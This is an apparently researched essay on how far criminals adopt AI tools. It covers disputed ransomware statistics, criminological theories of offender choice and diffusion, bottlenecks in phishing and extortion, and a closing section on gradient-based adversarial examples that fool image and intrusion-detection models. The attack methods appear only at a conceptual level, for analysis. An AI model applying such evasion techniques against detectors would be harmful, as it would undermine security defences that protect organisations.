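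News coverage then dropped the remaining qualifications. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it described almost every major gang as using AI, without giving evidence, and that it treated Emotet, malicious software that had been defunct for years, as driven by AI. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

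The withdrawal does not show that ransomware gangs weren't using AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's evidence that companies called in after attacks still found the classic ways in, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. This is good evidence that AI had not replaced the old methods, but weaker evidence that gangs weren't using AI, because a gang can get in with a stolen password and still use a chatbot for everything else.

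The 84% figure, from October 2026, comes instead from a poll of 1,200 IT and security staff in nine countries by Semperis, which sells software to protect the systems that control who can log in to a company's network. The victims decided whether AI was involved. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", which could cover anything from a polished email to a fully automated intrusion.

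The 84% may be a share of attacks, as Semperis presents it, or of surveyed victims, as CBS News reported it. The two shares can differ a lot, since 69% of respondents said ransomware gangs had targeted them more than once in the year. If one of four attacks on a company involved AI, the company would count as a victim of AI, but only a quarter of the attacks on it would count as AI attacks.

Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. These add up to the headline figure of 84%, which may be a coincidence, because the first is a share of all respondents and the second a share of ransomware victims. But if the headline figure does combine them, over half of it consists of attacks on AI systems, which an intruder can carry out without using AI.

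Proofpoint (2026), which sells email security, asked a better question, about the difference AI made to an attack. It surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April 2026, and 65% of the organisations affected by ransomware said that AI had made the attack more effective. However, respondents had experienced only the attack that happened, and had to guess how it would have gone without AI.

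| Figure | Share of what | What counted | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.83% | Attacks by ten gangs in 2024 | Any attack by a gang labelled as an AI user | Siegel and colleagues |
| 84% | Attacks, or surveyed victims | AI used "in some way" | Staff polled by Semperis |
| 65% | Organisations affected by ransomware | AI made the attack more effective | Staff polled by Proofpoint |
| About 2% | All complaints to the FBI in 2025 | A complaint linked to AI | The FBI, from victims' reports |

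None of the four contradicts the others. The FBI's figure covers every kind of online crime, and most people who complain to the FBI have no security team to look for signs of AI. Most ransomware gangs could be using AI for something while only a small minority of fraud victims notice it and total harm is only slightly higher than it would be without AI.

### Evidence that AI made a difference

According to Greenberg (2026), Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, similarly said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it. If he is right, AI should lead to more or easier break-ins, but not necessarily larger ransoms.

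The figures on harm from ransomware are mixed. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack in the past year, found that median ransom demands and payments had fallen but the average cost of recovery had risen. In the Semperis survey, the share of organisations paying a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Gangs were apparently using AI more while getting paid less often. This is hard to reconcile with a large increase in harm per attack, but it doesn't rule out uplift. Defenders may also have improved, and the gangs might have done worse without AI. A gang can also earn more by attacking more often, even if a smaller share of victims pay.

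Comparing crime before and after a new tool's release has a similar weakness. Hughes and colleagues cite Luu and Samuel, who found more reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT than before it. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having contributed, but many other factors that affect cryptocurrency scams changed over the same period, including the price of cryptocurrency.

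A more direct approach is to compare offenders who use AI with those who don't. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that AI tools make online scams considerably larger and more profitable. They caution that this might reflect only a small group of innovators. Those innovators may also have earned more than other scammers before adopting AI. A much better test would be to follow the same scammers' income before and after they adopted AI, and compare it with that of similar scammers who hadn't yet done so.

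## How offenders weigh a new tool

An offender decides whether to use an AI tool long before researchers can measure its effect. Criminologists have studied this kind of choice for decades, though mostly in crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery. Their theories suggest several reasons an offender might reject a tool that works, and some of these reasons have much better evidence than others.

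### The rational choice perspective

The usual starting point is the *rational choice perspective* of the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke. *The Reasoning Criminal* (2017), first published in 1986, argues that offenders choose crimes that seem to serve a purpose, such as money, excitement or revenge. They can easily choose badly because their information, ability and time are limited, a condition theorists call *bounded rationality*.

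Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, describe reasoning as the offender's way of getting what they want with as few drawbacks as possible. Their analyses of how people carry out crimes usually take the desire to offend as given, which they defend as part of a "good-enough" theory for practical crime prevention. This simplification suits existing offenders choosing between tools, because they have already decided to offend, but it suits newcomers less well, since AI may be part of why they are considering crime.

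### An invented example

Suppose a fraudster succeeds in 2% of attempts and gains $5,000 from each success. A new AI tool would raise the success rate to 3%, which is worth an extra $50 per attempt on average. But it would also raise the chance of capture from 0.1% to 0.2% per attempt. If the fraudster puts the total cost of capture at $100,000, the added risk costs $100 per attempt. An uplift evaluation would show a success ratio of 1.5, but the fraudster would be $50 per attempt better off without the tool.

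If the tool adds only 0.02 percentage points of risk, the added risk costs $20, and the fraudster gains $30 per attempt by switching. All figures in this example are invented.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected gain | Chance of capture | Expected loss | Net per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current method | 2% | $100 | 0.10% | $100 | $0 |
| New tool | 3% | $150 | 0.20% | $200 | −$50 |
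| New tool, smaller added risk | 3% | $150 | 0.12% | $120 | $30 |

On these figures the current method only breaks even, so a real fraudster would need a better return, or a more optimistic view of the risk, to bother with it. That doesn't affect the choice between tools, which depends only on the differences. Switching pays if

Δ*p* × *G* > Δ*q* × *C*

where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of success, *G* the gain from a success, Δ*q* the increase in the chance of capture and *C* the cost of capture. Here the two sides are equal when the added risk is 0.05 percentage points. The formula leaves out effort. If the riskier version of the tool also saved work that the fraudster valued at more than $50 per attempt, switching would pay after all.

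Offenders also differ in how much they have to lose. If the tool adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of capture, it is worth using for anyone who puts the cost of capture below $50,000. At 0.02 points, that limit rises to $250,000. A newcomer with no assets and no criminal business to protect might therefore adopt a tool that an established gang leader would refuse. If many offenders fall between the two limits, they could adopt the tool at about the same time once they believed the risk had fallen.

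Offenders can't measure the risk of getting caught when they use a new tool. A fraudster whose risk was 0.1% per attempt would get caught about once in 1,000 attempts, and at 0.12% about once in 830. Nobody could learn that difference from personal experience. Offenders have to guess the risk from news reports, rumours and what happens to people they know, and they decide whether to adopt the tool based on that guess.

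### Certainty and severity of punishment

In the formula, doubling the added chance of capture has the same effect as doubling the severity of the consequences. Real offenders don't seem to treat the two alike. Nagin reviews decades of research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work by the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

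Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment particularly convincing. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts and face much heavier punishment. Hjalmarsson found that young American men estimated their chance of going to jail for car theft as 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia.

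The other two studies did find deterrence. Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians who faced at least 25 years in prison for their next serious offence with similar people who didn't, and found arrest rates about 20% lower in the first group. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found in an experiment that the near-certain prospect of even a short jail term made people who owed court fines much more likely to pay. Punishment evidently has to be somewhat severe to deter people, but adding years to an already long sentence has little further effect.

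Evidence on how the risk of being caught affects offending comes mostly from changes in policing. When Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols in high-crime places, calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Surveys also find that people who think they are likely to get caught report less offending. The surveys are weaker evidence because people who have offended without being caught may have learned to think the risk is low.

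Nagin's explanation for the difference fits the formula fairly well. Somebody who is arrested can lose their job, their reputation and the respect of their family, whatever sentence the court passes. If most of the $100,000 in the example comes from the arrest itself, doubling the prison term raises *C* by much less than double. A higher chance of arrest makes the offender more likely to bear all of *C*.

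How far this applies to online crime is much less certain. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly by being visible before a crime, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little to the risk of capture. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes like fraud changed less. An online fraudster considering an AI tool never sees a patrol and worries mostly about leaving evidence for investigators, and researchers have studied this part of deterrence the least.

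### Crime scripts

Most crimes consist of several steps, although the example treats each attempt as a single event. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* describes these steps as a script, an idea borrowed from cognitive science. People know how to behave in a restaurant because they have learned a sequence of entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A *crime script* similarly sets out the ordered steps of a type of crime, from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. A professional car thief, for example, has to steal the car, hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over.

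Cornish also drew on a theory of how people acquire skills. A learner begins with separate facts and small steps and has to think about each one. With practice, the steps become a routine that needs little thought. If criminal skill develops this way, an experienced offender who changes tools must not only pay for the new one but also think about the steps again, which makes mistakes more likely for a while, whereas a novice has no routine to disrupt.

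But experienced offenders may also be better at fitting a new tool into their scripts. Cornish stressed that these scripts are flexible, because victims resist, plans fail and offenders need alternatives. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the script the tool changes. A fraudster can have a chatbot translate a message and leave the rest of the scam unchanged, but a hacker who hands a whole intrusion to an AI agent has to give up the old routine and learn to supervise the agent.

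Cornish offered scripts mainly to organise information for crime prevention, and he did not test whether habit makes offenders slow to change. When he fitted existing research on car theft into a script, he found gaps in what the researchers had recorded. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, want to build on the approach but consider its psychological foundation unclear and too narrow. Scripts are therefore more reliable as descriptions of what an offender has to do than of what the offender thinks.

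### Efficiency and security in criminal groups

In a criminal group, every tool and every member affects everyone else's safety. In 2007 Morselli, Giguère and Petit argued that criminal networks face a trade-off between efficiency and security. Members who communicate often can work faster and earn more, but each contact gives the police another chance to find them. Morselli and colleagues expected profit-driven groups to lean towards efficiency because they want money soon, and ideological groups such as terrorists to lean towards security because they can wait.

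They illustrated the argument by contrasting a criminal network with a terrorist one, but later evidence has been mixed. Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, note that studies do not consistently find a clear divide between the two types of network. They attribute some of the inconsistency to method. Researchers often infer a group's priorities from the pattern of contacts between its members, but they define contacts differently, and the same pattern can have several causes.

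Manzi and Calderoni's study, published in March 2026, compares strategies within one kind of crime. They simulated a drug trafficking organisation on a computer, using details from a major police investigation in Naples. The simulated groups favoured efficiency, security or something in between. The researchers varied how many members the police arrested and when, and tracked each group's survival, membership and revenue over five simulated years. The efficient groups did better when police made few arrests, while the secure groups were more likely to survive when police made many, partly because their low profile delayed police action.

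Manzi and Calderoni wrote the trade-off into the simulation's rules by making efficient groups earn more but easier to detect, so the simulation can't establish that the trade-off exists. In the simulation, neither strategy was always better, even among groups in the same business. If that holds in the real world, the same AI tool could suit a fraud gang that the police mostly ignore but be a poor choice for a ransomware gang that several countries are hunting.

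A gang that replaces its translators and junior programmers with an AI model has fewer people who might inform on it. But if the model runs on a company's servers, the company may keep records of the gang's requests. The gang can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but then it needs someone who knows how to do that.

### How a tool spreads

Rational choice theory concerns one person's decision. Everett Rogers's theory of diffusion, which Dupont and colleagues used to interpret their forum threads, also covers how people influence one another. Rogers described five stages, from first hearing of a tool to keeping it or giving it up: *knowledge*, *persuasion*, *decision*, *implementation* and *confirmation*. People often form their opinion of a tool by talking to others, and they usually try it before deciding whether to adopt it. Only someone who reaches implementation and keeps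 using the tool counts as an adopter.

Five features of a tool, as potential users see them, affect how fast it spreads. *Relative advantage* is how much better the tool seems than what they already use, which is roughly the net gain in the invented example. *Compatibility* is how well it fits their needs and values, and *complexity* is how hard it is to understand and use. *Trialability* is how easily they can try it before committing to it. *Observability* is how easily other people can see the results.

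General-purpose chatbots are very easy to try, because anyone can use one for free, and fairly simple to use. Crime differs most from ordinary business in observability, meaning how easily people can see a tool's results for others. A farmer can see how a neighbour's new crop is doing, but fraudsters rarely see each other's accounts, and any who show off their profits risk alerting the police. Offenders may therefore take longer than other people to find out that a tool works.

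The share of people who have adopted a successful innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Rogers divided the population into *innovators* (the first 2.5%), *early adopters* (13.5%), the *early majority* (34%), the *late majority* (34%) and *laggards* (16%). The early adopters matter most for the spread, because others respect their opinions. Once they have all adopted, the total is still only 16%, and the steepest part of the curve comes next. The percentages are set by convention, and real curves can be much steeper or flatter.

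The curve is hard to use for forecasting because its flat early part looks the same as the complete history of a tool that failed. An S-shape in past data also doesn't prove that offenders learned from one another. In the invented example, a steady fall in the added risk would produce an S-shape without any contact between offenders, if most of their ratings of how bad capture would be fell near the middle of a range and few fell near the ends.

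Criminal innovations can also disappear before they finish spreading. Tremblay (1986), in *Designing Crime*, studied a short-lived wave of credit card frauds against banks in Montreal and Toronto that followed the introduction of a cheque guarantee programme in 1978. Unlike a new seed variety, which keeps working however many farmers plant it, a new fraud gives banks more reason to stop it as it spreads.

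Hughes and colleagues argue that innovation is also harder for criminals than for legal innovators because criminals have no major source of outside investment, no institutions to protect a new idea from competitors, and poor channels for sharing information. Offenders also tend to copy early successes instead of exploring everything a technology could do, so they could adopt it heavily for a few uses and hardly at all for others that would pay just as well.

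### "Change retardants"

Rogers's theory developed largely in fields such as farming and public health, where officials wanted innovations to spread. But police, software companies and banks all want criminal innovations to fail. Dupont and colleagues therefore propose adding *change retardants* to the theory, their term for anything that discourages or delays the adoption of an innovation.

Offenders may reject or abandon a new tool for several reasons. Contradictory information can leave them unable to decide, and rumours can damage the reputation of those who promote the tool. Fear of arrest or betrayal can stop offenders from cooperating. Established security habits may rule out untested technology. Well-publicised failures can keep people from seeing a tool's benefits, and if people come to see it as a liability, those who already use it may give it up.

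The list is plausible, but Dupont and colleagues did not test any of it. Their forum threads show that offenders had doubts, not that the doubts delayed anyone. The mix of doubts also fits the idea poorly. Scepticism about AI's real value was the focus of 8.8% of the conversations, while worries about exposure to the police or other criminals were the focus of only 3.2%. People in any trade ask whether a new product works, and Dupont and colleagues mention research showing that small legal businesses are often slow to adopt useful technology. The count may understate fear, though, since the most frightened offenders are probably the least likely to discuss it on a forum.

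Several of the retardants also overlap with Rogers's five features. A tool that conflicts with security habits has low compatibility, and one that people regard as a liability has little relative advantage. The more original idea is that somebody may create these obstacles deliberately. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could discredit sellers of criminal AI tools, flood the market with fakes or plant stories about users who got caught. If police did this on some forums but not on similar ones, researchers could test whether the obstacles slow adoption by comparing the two groups before and after. Without such a test, it is too easy to attribute any slow adoption to one of the retardants after the fact.

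The surge in forum members' use of Claude for coding from January 2026 suggests that adoption frictions can quickly lose their effect. The police were still a threat, so the tool had apparently improved enough to outweigh whatever fear remained. But much of the coding that even criminals do is harmless in itself and carries little risk, so the same people may still have been wary of using AI to attack a victim.

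### Impulse, error and imitation

Many offenders do not weigh costs and benefits the way the example assumes. *Uncertainty and heuristics in offender decision-making* (2022) concludes that neither rational choice nor expected utility, the kind of calculation in the example, adequately explains their decisions, particularly when drug addiction is involved. This is a serious problem for theories of street crime. It may matter less for frauds and intrusions that take weeks of planning, though even careful planners can misjudge the risk.

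Other people's influence also makes it harder to explain planned crime as the result of weighing costs and benefits. In 2001 Wortley argued that situations can create the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity. People steal because their friends do, or falsify accounts because their boss tells them to, and they weigh the costs later, if at all. Cornish and Clarke replied that this does not apply to most offending, but they expanded their list of crime prevention techniques from 16 to 25, partly to account for it. An employee of a scam call centre uses whatever software the manager installs, so in an organised group the manager's assessment of a new tool may be the only one that matters.

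Beginners may not be looking for the most efficient tool. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking value the friends and sense of identity they get from learning in a community as much as the knowledge. A chatbot that teaches hacking in private offers neither the friends nor the sense of identity. This friction doesn't come from risk or profit, so making the chatbot better at hacking wouldn't necessarily remove it.

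Errors can speed adoption as well as slow it. A reckless offender may take up a tool that a careful one would reject, and a nervous one may refuse a tool that is safe. Offenders who choose badly earn less or go to prison, and others copy those who seem to be doing well. Offenders as a group can then end up behaving roughly as the formula predicts, even if few of them ever calculated anything. But this takes time, and they may copy someone who was merely lucky.

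Nearly all of this research predates generative AI or concerns other crimes, and the older studies mostly deal with methods that changed slowly. A burglar who decided a new kind of lock pick wasn't worth the trouble could reasonably stick to that decision for years, but an offender who gave up on an AI model in 2025 was judging a product that its developer would soon replace. Nothing in the criminology shows how often such offenders try again.

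## Methods that already work and bottlenecks AI leaves in place

A new tool has to do better than what offenders already use, and much of that is free or nearly free. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, ready-made scripts still dominate coding for cybercrime. Developers sell a script while it works well and give it away once it becomes less effective. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a script instead saves little money and has to find and fix the chatbot's mistakes. One forum member remarked that another seemed to be wasting a lot of computing power on a fairly simple task.

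The old methods still work. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that reports call almost every cybercrime sophisticated, including very ordinary ones. Attackers got in by phishing in just over half of the incidents that the security company Cisco Talos investigated between March and June 2026, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026). Some of those attackers may have used AI, but phishing is a much older method.

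### Innovating only when necessary

In *Beyond the Hype*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that cybercriminals tend to innovate when a source of income closes, not when a new technology appears. So many organisations have weak defences that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited. A gang whose phishing emails work can send more of them, while a new method takes time to develop and may fail. Many groups have also split up in the past couple of years, and they do the minimum that works.

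Losing existing income would give criminals a much stronger reason to adopt AI. Suppose a gang earns $1 million a year, and a new AI tool would raise that to $1.1 million. Learning to use it would halve the gang's income for three months, costing it $125,000. The gang would need 15 months to earn that back, and by then the police might have caught its members or the tool might be obsolete. If better defences cut the gang's current income to $400,000 a year but the tool would still raise it to $1.1 million, the same three months would cost only $50,000, and the gang would earn that back in under a month.

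Lyne and MacColl expect criminals to keep experimenting with AI agents but not to adopt them widely "unless existing methods significantly decrease in profitability". They mention reports of JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that used an AI agent. People still chose its targets, built its infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage.

The argument does not fully support the forecast. Lyne and MacColl also accept that criminals innovate when it increases their profits, so a cheap enough agent could spread while the old methods still paid. To rule that out, they would need to show that gangs with a good income don't look for a better one. An effectively unlimited supply of victims would make this more plausible, because a gang with a better tool would take nothing from its competitors. In most legal businesses, by contrast, firms that ignore a better tool lose customers to those that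 use it. The rise in AI-run intrusions reported from September 2026 tested the forecast within weeks.

### How ransomware became profitable

Ransomware is Lyne and MacColl's main historical evidence. Early attempts at online extortion made little money, and ransomware became a major criminal business only in the late 2010s. It used many of the same elements as banking malware (malicious software for stealing from online bank accounts), which had existed for nearly a decade.

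According to Lyne and MacColl, most of the change was in how gangs did business. Gangs moved from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. They ran each attack by hand and tailored the data theft and the ransom demand to the victim. Specialists took over parts of the work, and some gangs organised themselves like companies. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect payment. Gangs also built brands, partly for notoriety and partly so that victims would trust them in negotiations.

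This history is good evidence that business methods mattered more than hacking techniques, but weaker evidence that criminals wait for an income stream to close. Lyne and MacColl don't identify one that closed before ransomware took off. Cryptocurrency looks more like a new technology that created an opportunity, a pattern they consider unusual.

### Six stages of criminal innovation

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general model. It compares cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups and divides the growth of a new kind of crime into six stages. The last column of the table illustrates the stages with ransomware.

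| Stage | Meaning | In ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before the crime is possible | Cryptocurrency, and organisations that can pay |
| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources an offender needs to start | Hacking skills, which newcomers can rent |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first attempts | Specialisation and larger targets |
| Bottlenecks | Whatever holds back that growth | Time to deal with each victim |
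| Defenders | Whether anybody is able and motivated to stop it | Many organisations with weak security |
| Saturation | Limits that finally end the growth | Competition for servers and hijacked computers |

Criminals lack outside investors, so a gang has to pay for new tools out of its own profits, and a failed experiment comes out of its members' pay. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, compares gangs' finances to those of an ice-cream stall.

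The model helps explain how AI can be useful to criminals without producing much more crime. A chatbot that writes code lowers a barrier to entry, but Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was not what limited most cybercrime. It was harder to automate administration, customer management and cashing out, especially while the police and internet companies were trying to disrupt them. *Crime is boring* similarly describes an industry in which poorly paid contractors do the tedious maintenance work.

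AI may eventually help with that work too. In forum threads from the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues found some discussion of using agents, mostly for dull administrative tasks and running bots. If agents become good at these tasks, they could help criminals more than a better hacking model would.

### How much one faster step can add

When one person does all the work, the gain from AI depends on how much of that work it takes over. If writing takes up a share *s* of the time spent on each scam, and AI reduces the writing time to zero, the scammer's output can rise at most by a factor of

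1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI eliminates the time a scammer spends writing, they can run about 11% more scams if writing took 10% of their time, and five times as many if it took 80%.

When different people do each step of a crime, the slowest step limits how many crimes they can complete. A gang that can break into 20 companies a month but negotiate with only five will complete at most five extortions a month, even if it doubles its break-ins to 40.

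The ransomware gang Cl0p may have reached the limit of how many victims it could manage when, in 2023, it exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and obtained data on more than a thousand victims at once. Lyne and MacColl cite signs that the gang had trouble handling so many. They conclude that models good at finding software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, are unlikely to change ransomware much, because gangs already have enough access to victims.

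One gang's apparent difficulties are weak evidence for that conclusion. A gang with more victims than it can deal with can also benefit from the extra ones, because it can choose those likely to pay most. In the harm equation, the number of completed extortions would stay the same, but the loss from each one, *L*, would rise.

Other frauds also seem to have bottlenecks after the first contact with victims. One automated campaign of business email scams, in which the offender poses as a colleague or supplier, reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). Offenders can clearly reach many people quickly, but they also need a bank account to receive any money that an employee transfers.

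The security company Fortra, which contributes data to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), considers a gang it calls Scripted Sparrow dominant in these scams. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the gang controls a vast network of "mule" accounts for moving stolen money, mostly at American banks. Fortra counted 88% more wire-transfer scams than in the previous quarter and attributed much of the increase to this gang. The accounts may explain much of the gang's advantage, although any gang that stole so much would need many accounts.

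### Phishing after Freenom

The closure of Freenom is the best-measured case of a possible bottleneck, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda took it as a sign that something other than writing emails limited phishing. Freenom gave away web addresses in five country domains, including .TK. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Meta sued the company, alleging that it shielded its customers' identities even when shown evidence of illegal use. Freenom stopped giving out new addresses in January 2023, and phishers had used up their stocks by the middle of the year.

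| Quarter | Phishing attacks counted by APWG |
|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| April–June 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| July–September 2023 | 999,956 |
| October–December 2023 | 1,077,501 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

APWG's count of phishing attacks fell by 38% between the first and third quarters of 2023. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes the initial fall only "in part" to Freenom, whose addresses had accounted for 14% of phishing attacks in past years. At that share, losing all of Freenom's attacks would have removed about 227,000 from the record first-quarter count, little more than a third of the total fall of about 624,000. Freenom's share may have been higher by then, but it would have to have been about 38% to explain the whole fall.

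APWG's way of counting is a bigger problem for Lukošiūtė and Swanda's inference, because an "attack" in these figures is a phishing website, not an email. A shortage of free web addresses therefore lowers the count, while a more persuasive email that leads to the same website doesn't raise it. The fall is good evidence that phishers depended on cheap addresses, but it is little evidence about whether better emails would have caught more victims.

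Phishers also adapted quickly. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* reports that attacks rose 21% from the previous three months, even though the number of domains used for phishing fell 15%. Phishers averaged 2.6 attacks per domain, up from 1.8. APWG's figures show the recovery coming later, at the end of the year. Phishers also moved to services that let customers set up a site under the provider's own address. Interisle, a consulting firm that studies phishing, found that attacks through such services more than doubled, to over 16% of the total. CircleID's *Phishers Exploit Cybercrime Supply Chain Despite Availability of Effective Countermeasures* (2024) still found this shift in nearly four million phishing reports from May 2023 to April 2024.

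Phishers had relied on Freenom for years and found alternatives within months of losing it, which fits Lyne and MacColl's argument well. It also suggests that a real bottleneck can be short-lived.

Since then, the count has shown no obvious effect from AI. It fell from almost five million attacks in 2023 to 3.76 million in 2024 and was 3.8 million in 2025, according to APWG (2026). June 2026 had the highest monthly total since April 2023, but one month is weak evidence of a trend. The number of email campaigns with different subject lines might be a better indicator, since AI makes it easy to vary the wording. That number rose from 68,013 in the last quarter of 2023 to 83,951 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of only 23%. However, APWG warns that some email systems now stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, so the true increase could be larger.

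### Why a worse email can earn more

Some scammers may not want more convincing emails. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argues that an implausible story can help scammers find the most gullible people. In the typical scam, a stranger promises a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. As Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* explains, sending the email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time. People who reply but never pay are *false positives*, and an absurd story puts most of them off at the start.

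Herley's mathematics also shows that as potential victims become rarer, the fraction of them worth pursuing drops dramatically. The scammer's profit is

profit = *V* × *G* − *R* × *c*

where *V* is the number of people who pay, *G* the gain from each, *R* the number who reply and *c* the cost of dealing with each reply. In the invented example below, each victim pays $1,000.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at $1 per reply |
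|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |
| Implausible | 50 | 8 | $7,000 | $7,950 |

At $20 per reply, the plausible email catches more victims but loses money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore suggest that researchers who test how convincingly a model writes may be testing the wrong skill. A more relevant test might be whether the model can write suspicious emails that attract only the best targets.

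But AI can also answer the replies. In the example, the plausible email becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $2.11. If a chatbot can handle most of each conversation, scammers no longer have Herley's reason to avoid good writing. That reason never applied well to phishing for passwords, because a fake login page collects them automatically and the phisher loses nothing when a visitor leaves without typing one.

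The evidence for Herley's explanation is also incomplete. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send the Nigerian story because they can't afford anything better. Scammers who used the story only for lack of skill or money should have dropped it once free chatbots could write a better one, while those using it to select victims should have kept it. Comparing scam emails from before and after 2022 could help settle which explanation is right.

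### More output, less money for each unit

Even a tool that removes a bottleneck may not make offenders much richer if everyone uses it. Hughes and colleagues found signs of this in search spam, in which people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. From 2024, many forum members complained that their income and success rates were falling. They blamed chatbots, which people were using instead of search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. Many responded by using language models to produce more pages, to make up for earning less from each.

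Forum members also shared methods for having ChatGPT write eBooks to sell, but such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of copying, editing and making the text sound human. Since January 2026, members have reported falling prices for software services, and some have mentioned doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud.

In romance schemes, members thought that automated messages had made people more suspicious and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. Some scammers went back to having fewer, more personal conversations, which earned more from each victim. Lyne and MacColl assume that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited, which may be true of companies with weak security but seems not to be true in romance schemes.

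Saturation doesn't necessarily stop spammers from adopting AI. If others use it to triple their output and the income per page halves, a spammer who still writes every page by hand earns half as much as before, while the adopters earn 50% more, at least until returns fall further. Each spammer therefore has a reason to adopt AI, even if they would all have been better off without it.

Harm can grow even when the return per unit falls. In the same example, the scheme's total income rises by up to 50%, and the public has to deal with three times as much spam. Most of this evidence comes from forum members' own accounts of their earnings, and some of the decline had causes other than criminals' use of AI.

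### A decade of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples show how far research on an attack can be ahead of its criminal use. They are images or other data with small changes that make an AI model misclassify them. The best-known methods can search for barely noticeable changes using the model's *gradients*, which measure how its output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper posted in 2013, made adversarial examples famous. These are inputs altered to fool a model. By early 2025 the paper had more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial examples in image classification, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda. Researchers had shown attacks that might fool self-driving cars and malware detectors. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals had used gradient-based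 attacks to cause harm in a real system. People who wanted to fool a camera usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

Research on detecting network intrusions reached a similar conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who used these methods, found none, and summed up the result as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) again reported no concrete evidence of such an attack. Outsiders normally cannot see a detector's gradients or query it freely, and simple random changes are much easier to make.

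Many supposedly real attacks on machine learning systems also turn out to be research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real criminal's goals, or ordinary security measures would have largely prevented it.

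Some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, since a system that makes a mistake doesn't record why. But a decade with almost no known cases is hard to explain if the methods were useful to many criminals. One reason is that these attacks often wouldn't have worked without access to the target's model. Where that was true, the methods gave criminals no uplift, so adoption friction can't explain why nobody used them.

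Making adversarial examples with gradients takes technical skill and, usually, access to a model's files, while anyone can type a question into a chatbot. Comparing the two still gives good reason not to assume that criminals will use whatever researchers demonstrate, but it is a poor basis for predicting a ten-year delay in criminal use of AI.

### Criminals as early adopters

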